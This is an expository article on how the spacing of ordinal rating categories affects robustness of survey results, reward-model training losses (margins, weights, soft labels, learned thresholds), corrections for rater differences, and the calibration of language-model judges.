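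The exceptions included two results that were significant at the 1% level. One paper found that education raised life satisfaction, but a coding with a cost of only 0.049 reverses the sign. In another, the effect of widowhood after five to six years changes sign at a cost of 0.081.

Recoding removed statistical significance more easily than it reversed a result's sign. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under at least one plausible recoding. Of those with p-values below 0.001, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every increasing recoding.

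Ratios between effects varied much more than signs. Nine of the studies estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income, so their results can be used to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing a job. The average ratio of the two coefficients could be anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible codings, and from −1 to −10 under all codings. Kaiser and Lepinteur give an example based on more than 1.2 million answers to a US survey. With equal spacing, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to offset unemployment. Codings with a cost (departure from equal spacing) of up to 0.2 give amounts from $186,000 to $312,000.

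Rescaling can change the ratio of two effects even when it can't change the sign of either. Suppose unemployment mainly pushes people into the lowest categories, while income mainly moves people between the middle ones. Widening the gaps between the lowest categories makes unemployment look worse relative to income, although both effects keep their direction. A developer may therefore be able to tell from ratings that accuracy and brevity both improve an answer, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter one.

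The problem extends beyond wellbeing. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of the wellbeing coefficients could change sign under some recoding, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk, 58% for trust and 44% for political preferences.

### The ranking of answers A and B

The same calculation applies to answers A and B. The test for irreversibility fails at once, because B's share of ratings minus A's is 0, −0.6, +0.4 and +0.4 at the four boundaries. The next question is how uneven a coding has to be before B loses its lead. For two sets of ratings, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula becomes

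smallest C = |mean of the differences| / (standard deviation of the differences × √(number of categories − 2))

as long as the resulting gaps are all positive. The mean of the four differences is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.409, so the smallest cost is 0.05 / (0.409 × 1.732), or about 0.07. The gaps that achieve it are 1.01, 1.19, 0.90 and 0.90. They turn the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 2.01, 3.21, 4.10 and 5. Answer A, with ten ratings in the middle category, then averages 3.21. So does B, with six ratings in the second category and four in the top one. Anything slightly more uneven in the same direction puts A ahead.

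A cost of 0.07 is below every average Kaiser and Lepinteur measured, the lowest of which was 0.12. B's lead is therefore fragile under ordinary scale use, but that doesn't make A the better answer. Uneven gaps help A only if the step from the second category to the third is relatively large. If raters make that step smaller than the others, B's lead grows. The cost measures only how much unevenness a reversal needs, so determining which answer the unevenness favours would require evidence about the relative sizes of the gaps.

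With ten ratings each, B's lead is also less than half its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Collecting more ratings would fix only that problem. If 1,000 people rated each answer and the shares stayed the same, the lead would be more than four times its standard error, but the departure from equal spacing needed to remove it would still be 0.07, because the formula uses only the shares. In the published papers, significant results tended to be more robust, and significance was the strongest predictor of robustness, but it does not guarantee robustness in a very large dataset. Among coefficients with equally strong statistical support, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that those from larger samples were slightly easier to reverse.

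HelpSteer2 averages three scores, and comparisons between these averages can be nearly as fragile. A departure from equal spacing of about 0.13, close to the average departures measured, is enough that scores of 1, 3 and 3 no longer average higher than scores of 2, 2 and 2.

These benchmarks come from people rating their own life satisfaction, height and weight, and may not apply to raters who judge a chatbot's answers. Paid raters with written definitions of each category might space the categories differently. HelpSteer2's categories have names such as "borderline unhelpful" and "partially helpful", which could make the spacing less even, while most of the numbers from 0 to 10 have no verbal label.

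Kaiser and Vendrik report that people seem to depart further from equal spacing when a scale has as few as three options. The cost also depends on the number of categories, even when the relative unevenness is the same. On an 11-point scale, a cost of 0.174 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about 52% of the average gap. The same relative unevenness on a five-point scale would have a cost of 0.30, enough to reverse many more rankings than 0.174 would. Developers who want a benchmark for their own scale could give their raters the slider task, with the category descriptions in place of the numbers from 0 to 10.

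## Reward models that estimate the gaps between categories from data

A developer can try to infer the gaps between categories from raters' labels instead of asking raters to place sliders. Most work on this uses graded comparisons, in which a rater says which of two answers is better and by how much. HelpSteer2's raters, for instance, marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other.

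According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to record which response the rater preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of Llama 3, whose developers merged the top two of four preference levels and dropped the other two. This depends only on the order of the levels, but it loses information. Several teams have tried to keep that information by assigning numbers to the levels.

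### Strengths coded by hand

When A beats B, the standard Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. There are three common ways to add the strength of the preference, and each needs numbers that somebody has to choose:

| Method | Loss when A beats B | Example values, strongest level first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight | −w log σ(r(A) − r(B)) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
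| Soft label | −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A)) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

*Llama 2* (2023) introduced the margin. With a margin of 3, the preferred response A must score 3 points higher than the other response to have the same loss as a tie without a margin. *Llama 2* also tested margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both sets are equally spaced, and the original margins are three times the smaller ones. That difference would be harmless on an interval scale, but it matters here because stretching the margins doesn't change the steepness of the logistic curve.

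The reward model picked the better answer 62.5% of the time with no margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. But the large margins split the rewards more sharply into a high and a low cluster, and Meta's researchers warn that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation can be sensitive to such a change. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so a developer can hardly use it to choose between two codings that produce different distances between rewards.

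Meta dropped the margin for its next model because the benefit diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports no consistent improvement from the margin in its experiments. Some developers get the margin by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's, so that a 5 against a 2 gives a margin of 3. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) does this with the dataset's scores for one of its baselines. This method makes the loss depend on the numbers assigned to the rating categories. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead bases the margin on an estimate of each preference's strength.

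Wang and colleagues introduced the weights for HelpSteer2. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as showing it to the model three times. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7%. The models trained with the plain loss and with the margin loss both scored 91.5%.

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes little except the size of the training steps, but changing the ratios between weights can reverse a ranking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, describe a reward model called INF-ORM that codes the same three phrases as 10, 3 and 1, and they use those numbers as weights in a baseline of their own. Suppose one rater finds A "much better" than B, while two others find B "better" than A. The total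 loss is smallest when A's score minus B's score equals the logarithm of the total weight for A divided by the total weight for B. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, that is log(3/4), so B scores 0.29 higher. With 10, 3 and 1, it is log(10/6), so A scores 0.51 higher.

A soft label treats the strength as a probability p that A is the better answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method to Apple and gives the probabilities in the table as an example. The loss is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)), which for these values is 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Equal steps in probability therefore become unequal steps in reward, and the top step is 2.5 times the bottom one. Some developers estimate the probability instead of choosing it. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), for example, it can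 be the share of raters who prefer A.

Codes can also affect the labels before the loss is computed. Wang and colleagues coded the strengths from −3 to 3, averaged the labels as they had the ratings, and rounded the result. Two votes of "slightly better" and one of "much better" average 1.67, which rounds to "better", a label no rater chose. Raters could not declare a tie, but two votes of "slightly better" for one answer and one for the other round to 0. Wang and colleagues excluded the pairs labeled 0, 22% of the total, from their own training.

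### Thresholds in place of codes

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid codes by applying ordinal regression, the family of methods that includes the ordered logit and probit models, to graded comparisons.

The latent score is the difference in reward, s = r(A) − r(B). In the model, a rater perceives this difference with random noise added, and the label depends on which two thresholds the perceived value falls between. If the noise is logistic, the perceived value falls below a threshold t with probability σ(t − s). The probability of a label is therefore σ(t − s) at its upper threshold minus σ(t − s) at its lower threshold.

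Suppose the thresholds are at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and that A's true lead is 1:

| Perceived lead of A | Label for A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | Much worse | 1.8% |
| −3 to −1.5 | Worse | 5.8% |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | Slightly worse | 10.7% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | About the same | 19.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Slightly better | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 3 | Better | 25.8% |
| Above 3 | Much better | 11.9% |

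If the rater chose "better", the loss for this pair is −log 0.258, or 1.35. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to minimize the total loss over all pairs.

The calculation doesn't use the numbers attached to the labels, so changing the number for "better" from 2 to 20 leaves the fitted rewards unchanged. The same is true for single ratings, where the latent score is the reward of one answer. But the fitted rewards can still depend on the coding if someone made the labels by averaging and rounding codes, as in HelpSteer2, because a different coding could have produced different labels.

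### What fixes the distances between scores

The distances between the fitted scores depend on the assumed noise distribution. Suppose 50% of raters put answer X above some category boundary, 73% put Y above it and 88% put Z above it. With logistic noise, the answers are equally spaced, one unit apart. If the noise were spread evenly over a wide range, the distances would be proportional to the differences between the percentages, so the step from X to Y would be about 1.5 times the step from Y to Z.

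With several boundaries, the ratings can rule out some assumptions. Logistic noise of a fixed size implies that X and Y are the same distance apart at every boundary, and a developer can check whether they are. But no set of single ratings can rule out a transformation of the whole model, which is the freedom that Bond and Lang used to reverse comparisons of average happiness. A rating falls below a threshold t when

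score + noise < t

Applying any increasing function to both sides of the inequality leaves it true in exactly the same cases. If the function is the exponential, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the noise multiplies the score instead of being added to it. The two models differ only in whether the noise is equally large for good and bad answers, which cannot be determined from the ratings. Such a transformation preserves the order of the individual scores but not the distances between them.

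Learning the thresholds also creates a problem with the overall scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once the model places every training example in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. In the example, a lead of 1 between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 gives "slightly better" a probability of 24.5%. Multiplying all three numbers by ten raises it to 98.7%. When they trained without a correction, the thresholds and rewards kept growing.

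To fix this, they add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. They chose λ by trial, and the best values lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. Because the thresholds are squared, the penalty pulls hardest on the outermost ones, so it can change the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the unit. The method replaces several arbitrary numbers with one, λ, but the effect of λ is harder to see.

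### When comparisons fix the distances

Comparisons restrict how rewards can be rescaled more than single ratings do. Suppose answers X, Y and Z have rewards of 0, 3 and 5, so that Y leads X by 3 and Z leads Y by 2. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 9 and 25, which changes the leads to 9 and 16 and makes the second one larger. If raters consistently judge the first lead to be larger, the squared rewards are wrong, even though they put the three answers in the right order.

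One such judgement is still consistent with many other rewards, such as 0, 10 and 11. Comparing more answers narrows the possibilities. If a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a good one has a reward of 1, an answer that is as far above the first as it is below the second must have a reward of 0.5. Answers halfway between these must have rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out the general theory of difference measurement in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). If the order of the differences meets certain conditions, the numbers form an interval scale.

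The conditions are these:

- Raters can put all differences in a single consistent order, from the largest lead to the largest deficit.
- Swapping the answers reverses the order. If A's lead over B is at least as large as C's over D, then B's deficit is at least as large as D's.
- Differences add up. If A leads B by at least as much as A′ leads B′, and B leads C by at least as much as B′ leads C′, then A leads C by at least as much as A′ leads C′.
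- The set of answers is rich enough to contain one that marks off any smaller difference inside a larger one.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another, so enough equal small steps will always cover a large one.

The fourth condition is plausible as an approximation because a language model can produce answers of almost any quality. Seven labels give only a rough order of the differences, but the share of raters who choose "better" or "much better" could refine it. The third condition is most worth testing, which requires strength judgements for every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 can't be used for this test because it has only two answers per prompt. Afsharrad and colleagues test how well their model predicts labels, but a model can predict labels fairly well even if the conditions fail.

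HelpSteer2 offers some indirect evidence that preference-strength labels behave somewhat like differences between ratings. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference between the two answers' separate helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 1 for 58% of slight preferences and by 3 or 4 for 93% of strong ones. But the raters had scored both answers just before comparing them, and some may have subtracted one score from the other.

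Even if every condition holds, a different constant can still be added to the rewards for each prompt, as with any reward learned from comparisons. We also can't tell from the order of the judgements whether raters respond to differences or to ratios, so measuring a lead by subtraction is a convention. For example, the first gap is larger than the second both for rewards of 0, 3 and 5, where the differences between neighbours are 3 and 2, and for rewards of 1, 20 and 148, where the ratios are 20 and 7.4.

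### How well learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three small language models, and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark called RM-Bench. Their main method uses symmetric thresholds, so that "better" and "worse" are equally far from zero. The table compares its average accuracy with the highest score among the three methods that use hand-set numbers:

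| Starting model and training data | RewardBench, best hand-set method | RewardBench, learned thresholds | RM-Bench, best hand-set method | RM-Bench, learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 80.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
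| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 80.7% | 76.8% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 73.0% | 76.4% | 60.9% | 61.5% |

Learned thresholds beat the best of the three other methods in seven of the twelve settings, three each with Llama and Zephyr but only one with Mistral. This is a hard test, because a win requires beating all three methods. Averaged over all twelve settings, learned thresholds score 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. The advantage is modest, and some of it may be luck because the team used a single random seed.

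Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between categories, so the model's accuracy in predicting preference strength is more relevant. On 448 HelpSteer2 test examples, the model predicted exactly the right one of seven levels 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues report higher figures on HelpSteer3 validation data, about 55% exactly right and 85% within one level. On the HelpSteer2 examples used for training, the model came within one level 95.7% of the time.

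Always predicting 0 would come within one level of the label 55% of the time, since about 22% of the labels in HelpSteer2 as a whole are 0 and 33% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other. Learned thresholds clearly beat that at 72.5%, while the best hand-set method reached only 48.7%, even when the team fitted thresholds to its rewards after training. The zeros are a product of how the labels were coded. The 9,125 examples that Afsharrad and colleagues used match the size of the dataset with its rounded zeros left in, so the level they describe as "approximately equal" evidently consists of pairs on which raters disagreed.

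When the plain Bradley–Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer 3.8 higher on average, while the model with learned thresholds scored it only 0.5 higher. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the model with learned thresholds makes much less severe errors. But part of the improvement may only reflect a smaller unit, because the penalty on thresholds keeps that model's rewards in a narrow range and the plain model has no such penalty. Dividing each model's lead on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical lead on correctly ranked pairs would remove the unit from the comparison.

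The team also tested shifting labels by one level, with a coin flip deciding whether each shifted label moved up or down. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% however many labels they shifted, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They describe this as robustness to raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but the experiment tested only random noise. The noise was also fairly mild, since "slightly better" could become "about the same" or "better", but no preference could change direction. Accuracy fell further when the team replaced labels completely at random, to 75.7% with half of them replaced.

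Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. The extra noise is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so differences of a few points between methods in the table may also be due to chance.

### Labels that stand for a share of people

Liu and colleagues instead define each label by something outside the rating scale, the share of the population that prefers the first answer. They propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first answer and "slightly worse" means 25% would. These percentages then go into the soft-label loss.

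The method assumes that labels are unbiased, meaning that for every pair of answers A and B, the average label equals the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and raters can label A "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0). The labels are unbiased if 60% of raters choose "better" and 40% choose "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The loss is linear in the label, so its expected value is the same as if every rater had reported 0.8. Any two sets of unbiased labels therefore lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues prove that, with limited data, finer labels give a better guarantee than binary ones on how well the model generalises.

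The condition rules out recoding the labels. If half the raters choose "slightly better" and half choose "better", which counts as 1, the average is 0.875 when "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and 0.9 when it counts as 0.8. At most one of these averages can be the true share. The coding is therefore an empirical claim, which a developer could test by asking one large group for simple votes and another for graded labels on the same pairs.

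Liu and colleagues did not run that test. They used an existing reward model to calculate a probability for each pair, then drew labels at random in a way that guaranteed the condition held. The five levels were coded 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Models trained from a small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five, compared with 81.9% with the exact probabilities. So finer labels help if raters meet the condition, but the experiment provides no evidence that raters meet it. The studies of conversion tables for words like "likely" suggest that many raters would follow such a definition only in part.

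How many people prefer an answer is also different from how strongly they prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a typing error, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. Under the proposed guideline, raters should give the clean answer the top label. The resulting reward has a clear meaning as a measure of agreement, but a developer who wants to measure quality would have to show that agreement and quality are correlated.

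### An ordinal loss with an equally spaced reward

Chen, Wang and colleagues use ordered categories inside the reward model. For each answer, their model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9. Training on pairs of answers raises the probability that the answer people preferred has the higher rating. That probability depends only on the order of the ratings.

The final reward, however, assumes equal gaps between ratings, because Chen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying each of the nine ratings by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the model assigns one answer a 100% probability of a 5, and another a 50% probability of a 3 and a 50% probability of an 8. In the training calculation neither has an advantage, because each is equally likely to have the higher rating. But their rewards are 5 and 5.5, so the second answer gets the higher reward. If a rating of 5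 counted as 5.8, which is still below 6, the first would get the higher reward.

When the team used the most likely rating as the reward, which does not depend on the gaps between categories, accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points. They attribute the drop mainly to ties. Like the median of a few human ratings, a single category is too coarse to separate most answers. In another test, they changed which ratings counted as bad, normal and good. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, but that test kept equal gaps in the final average.

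A developer could also rank two answers by the probability that one has the higher rating, which is the quantity the model learns from. This would keep the method ordinal throughout. With three or more answers, however, these pairwise rankings can form a cycle, as majority votes can, and no single reward can represent a cycle.

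## Raters who use the same scale differently

A single set of gaps between categories can be right on average and still be wrong for individual raters. Suppose Ruth and Sam both think answer P is better than answer Q, but Ruth is generous and Sam is strict. They would give these scores:

| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 4 |
| Sam | 3 | 2 |

If both rate both answers, P has the higher average, 4 to 3. If Ruth rates only Q and Sam rates only P, Q gets a 4 and P gets a 3, so pooling the raw scores ranks Q above P even though both raters prefer P. As with the raters who meant different things by "likely", correcting this requires a separate function for each rater, and the methods for finding these functions rely on different assumptions about how raters differ.

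Under the theorem on separate ordinal scales, only rules that follow one rater survive every individual rescaling. We might conclude that a 4 from Ruth and a 3 from Sam, for different answers, are no help at all in ranking those answers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this is slightly too pessimistic. They suppose that a coin flip decides who rates which answer. No fixed rule is then guaranteed to beat guessing for every possible pair of raters, but a randomised rule is. It picks the answer with the higher score with probability

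(1 + w) / 2

where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap / (1 + gap).

If Ruth gets P, the scores are 5 and 2, and the rule correctly picks P 87.5% of the time. If Ruth gets Q, the scores are 4 and 3, and the rule picks P only 25% of the time. On average the rule is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. It works because both raters score P above Q, so if one assignment produces a gap in Q's favour, the other must produce a larger gap in P's favour. The advantage can be tiny, though, so a developer who wants a usable reward needs more ratings per person or stronger assumptions.

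### Letting each rater choose a scale

One option is to use only the order within each rater's own scores. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor do this for simulated robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). A person watches clips of a robot moving and sorts them into ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, the method takes one clip from each class, adds up the reward model's predictions over each clip, and ranks the clips by their totals. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its class number. For clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 with predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

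With one clip per class, the class numbers are ranks, so the calculation doesn't use the gaps between classes. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the rater makes no mistakes and the reward model is flexible enough, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that put every clip above all clips from lower classes. The ratings therefore don't determine the distances between rewards.

Eight people tried the method. Each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper, and chose how many classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models per participant and trained a robot with each. On both tasks, the robots learned faster and scored higher than with an earlier method. That method requires preset class boundaries and pulls each clip's predicted total towards the middle of its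 class.

The study is small, and it measured success by the simulator's built-in reward, although participants often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator scored alike. It also used separate reward models for each participant, so it did not combine different people's scales. A developer could pool raters by computing the loss within each person's ratings and summing the results. This would require several ratings per person, so Ruth's single score for Q would contribute nothing.

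### A shift and a stretch for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, assumes instead that raters differ in a simple way. A shared reward model predicts a reward for each answer, and each rater turns that reward into a score with a personal straight line:

score = stretch × reward + shift + noise

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's stretch and shift towards the average rater's. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

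variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

A person who gave many ratings has a small sampling variance, so their line is based mostly on their own ratings, while a person who gave few gets a line close to the average.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with the adjusted lines, which is 8.6% lower than with one line. Most of the gain came from the shifts. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the stretches reduced it by 0.7%. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, the full method reduced the error by 9.7%.

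The correction needs about five ratings per person, and it did worse than a single line with around three. It also increased the error for 28% of raters. *PEBS* warns that raters from under-represented groups may have few ratings, and the method pulls raters with few ratings hardest towards the average.

As long as the stretch is positive, the correction cannot change the order of one rater's scores, so in Raj's tests 68.3% of pairs were in the right order both with and without it. But it can change the order of scores from different raters, which is what Ruth and Sam need. Subtracting 2 from Ruth's scores lowers Q from 4 to 2, while P stays at 3.

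A straight line is justified only if each rater's scores form an interval scale. Raj's results suggest that this matters in practice. A formula predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of continuous ratings, but on MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, it predicted a gain of 18.0% when the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the method's assumption that differences between raters are normally distributed, and suggests that ordinal data would need another model.

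A small stretch is also ambiguous, because the rater may either use a narrow part of the scale or disagree with the reward model about which answers are good. According to *PEBS*, most of the variation in stretch on PRISM reflects differences in values. Dividing a rater's scores by a small stretch could therefore exaggerate a disagreement about content by treating it as caution in using the scale.

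Earlier experience with such corrections was mixed. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who found normalising reviewers' scores "significantly harmful". They also point out that reviewers often rate too few papers for their habits to be estimated reliably. Pulling the estimates towards the average helps with the shortage of data, but it still assumes a straight-line relationship, which may be wrong.

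### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have long had the same problem with essay graders. Their standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, treats the categories as ordinal and estimates the distances between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its formula, which for ratings of answers becomes

log(probability of category k / probability of category k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

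The model assigns a quality to each answer, a difficulty to each criterion, a severity to each rater, and a threshold to each pair of adjacent categories. The threshold is the value of quality minus difficulty at which a rater of severity 0 is equally likely to choose either category. Suppose this difference is exactly at the threshold between "good" and "very good". When they choose one of these two categories, Ruth, whose severity is −1, picks "very good" 73% of the time, and Sam, whose severity is 1, picks it 27% of the time.

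The model's main attraction is invariance, which means that a comparison of two answers should not depend on who rated them. If we write the formula for P and for Q with the same rater, criterion and step, then subtract one from the other, only the difference in quality remains. This difference is the same for Ruth, Sam or anyone else who fits the model. To estimate severity, we also need the raters to have some answers in common, at least through a chain of other raters. Otherwise we can't tell whether a rater was generous and saw poor answers or was strict and saw good ones.

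Severity moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount, so the model does not fit a rater who is usually generous but almost never awards the top category. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that allow for differences in response style and consistency, and for severity that changes as a rater works through a set. But if raters differ in consistency, the subtraction no longer gives the same number for every rater, although the same answer still comes out ahead. The unit of quality also depends on the logistic curve, as in the threshold models for reward, so invariance across raters does not prove that the latent scale has the right spacing.

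Researchers test the claim by checking whether the model's predictions match the ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, examines how large the prediction errors are on ratings of summaries, whether the estimates separate the summaries reliably, and whether raters use every category. A more direct test adds a term to the model for one rater on one criterion or type of content, which should be close to zero if the rater's severity is constant.

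When ratings fit the Rasch model poorly, followers of Rasch take this as a sign of trouble with the questions, the raters or the concept, and do not change the model. This protects the meaning of the scale. But a developer who removes the raters who don't fit may also remove a minority view of what makes an answer good.

### People and language models on one scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the model to compare language models with people. In their source data, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. They keep the comment and question estimates from the human ratings fixed and estimate the severity of nine language models on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations.

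Higher ratings mean more hateful here, so a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 came closest, at −0.18, then Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.26. Claude Opus 4.6 was at −0.49, GPT-OSS 120B at −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B below −1. Compared with a severity of 0, a severity of −0.76 roughly doubles the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent categories. Across 33 models, capability and severity had a correlation of 0.52, so more capable models tended to be closer to people.

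If severity were the only difference, a developer could subtract it and use the models in place of people. The tests for invariance show that it isn't:

- Of 90 terms for a particular model on a particular question, 30 differed significantly from zero. The models were quicker than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally slower to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.
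- Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful category were 1.84 times as high in the original order.
- Severity depended on the group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, while most were slower to flag comments about gay people.

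Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92) but spread the most extreme questions further apart. On three of those questions the thresholds were badly out of order, which in the scaling model means that some middle categories are not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with one another on the question about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement does not show that the categories work as an ordered scale. Human ratings also produced faulty thresholds on the genocide question, which is why the dataset's creators had already reduced it from five categories to two.

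This evidence covers only hate speech, but judges of chatbot answers also have systematic habits. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fit one model to both scores and pairwise choices on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The model includes terms for a judge's severity and other biases. The corrected and uncorrected rankings of chatbots had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of chatbots in ten switched order if there were no ties. They report estimates only for judges' bias towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model family, so severity alone may account for little of the change.

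### Judges with the right order and the wrong scale

Ruth and Sam would look identical to anyone who checked only whether they ranked answers alike. Developers often choose language-model judges by that kind of check. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a paralegal who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order but accepts none, while the paralegal accepts three.

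Lyu and Thompson looked for this problem in 45,796 ratings of AI-written work by people with experience in the relevant occupation. They compared 33 judge configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and other settings) with the workers on 4,501 of these ratings. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the workers' order, with ties counting as half:

| Rater | Pair accuracy | Mean score relative to workers | Share accepted |
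|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, one answer at a time | among the lowest | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |

The share of work judged acceptable, which an employer would probably want to know, ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% depending on the judge. The highest figure came from Llama, which gave nearly every answer the same score and so hardly ranked them at all, making it a poor example of right order and wrong scale. A better example is a fine-tuned judge with almost the same pair accuracy (59.6%) as Claude Opus 4.7. Their average scores differed by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and the fine-tuned judge accepted about 90% of the work. Shifting a judge's scores is not always enough to correct them. GPT-OSS had an almost correct average, but its scores were bunched near the cut-off, so it accepted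 too much work.

The conclusions about occupations also changed. Workers accepted most of the sampled work in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%.

Lyu and Thompson then rescaled each judge's scores by fitting a separate increasing function, without assuming it was a straight line. This brought every judge's average to within 0.003 points of the workers' average, except for one judge with incomplete data. But when they applied the cut-off of 7 to the corrected scores, the share accepted was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points, because predictions of an average rating are less spread out than the ratings themselves. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to at most 0.1 percentage points. A constant estimated from the workers' ratings did about as well without using any judge, so the accuracy came from the human labels.

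Rescaling also could not improve the ordering, which was only moderately good. The best judge reached a pair accuracy of 65.8%, while a simple statistical model trained on the words in the answers reached 64.3%. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the rest is disagreement among workers, but Lyu and Thompson could not tell how much because each answer had only one rating.

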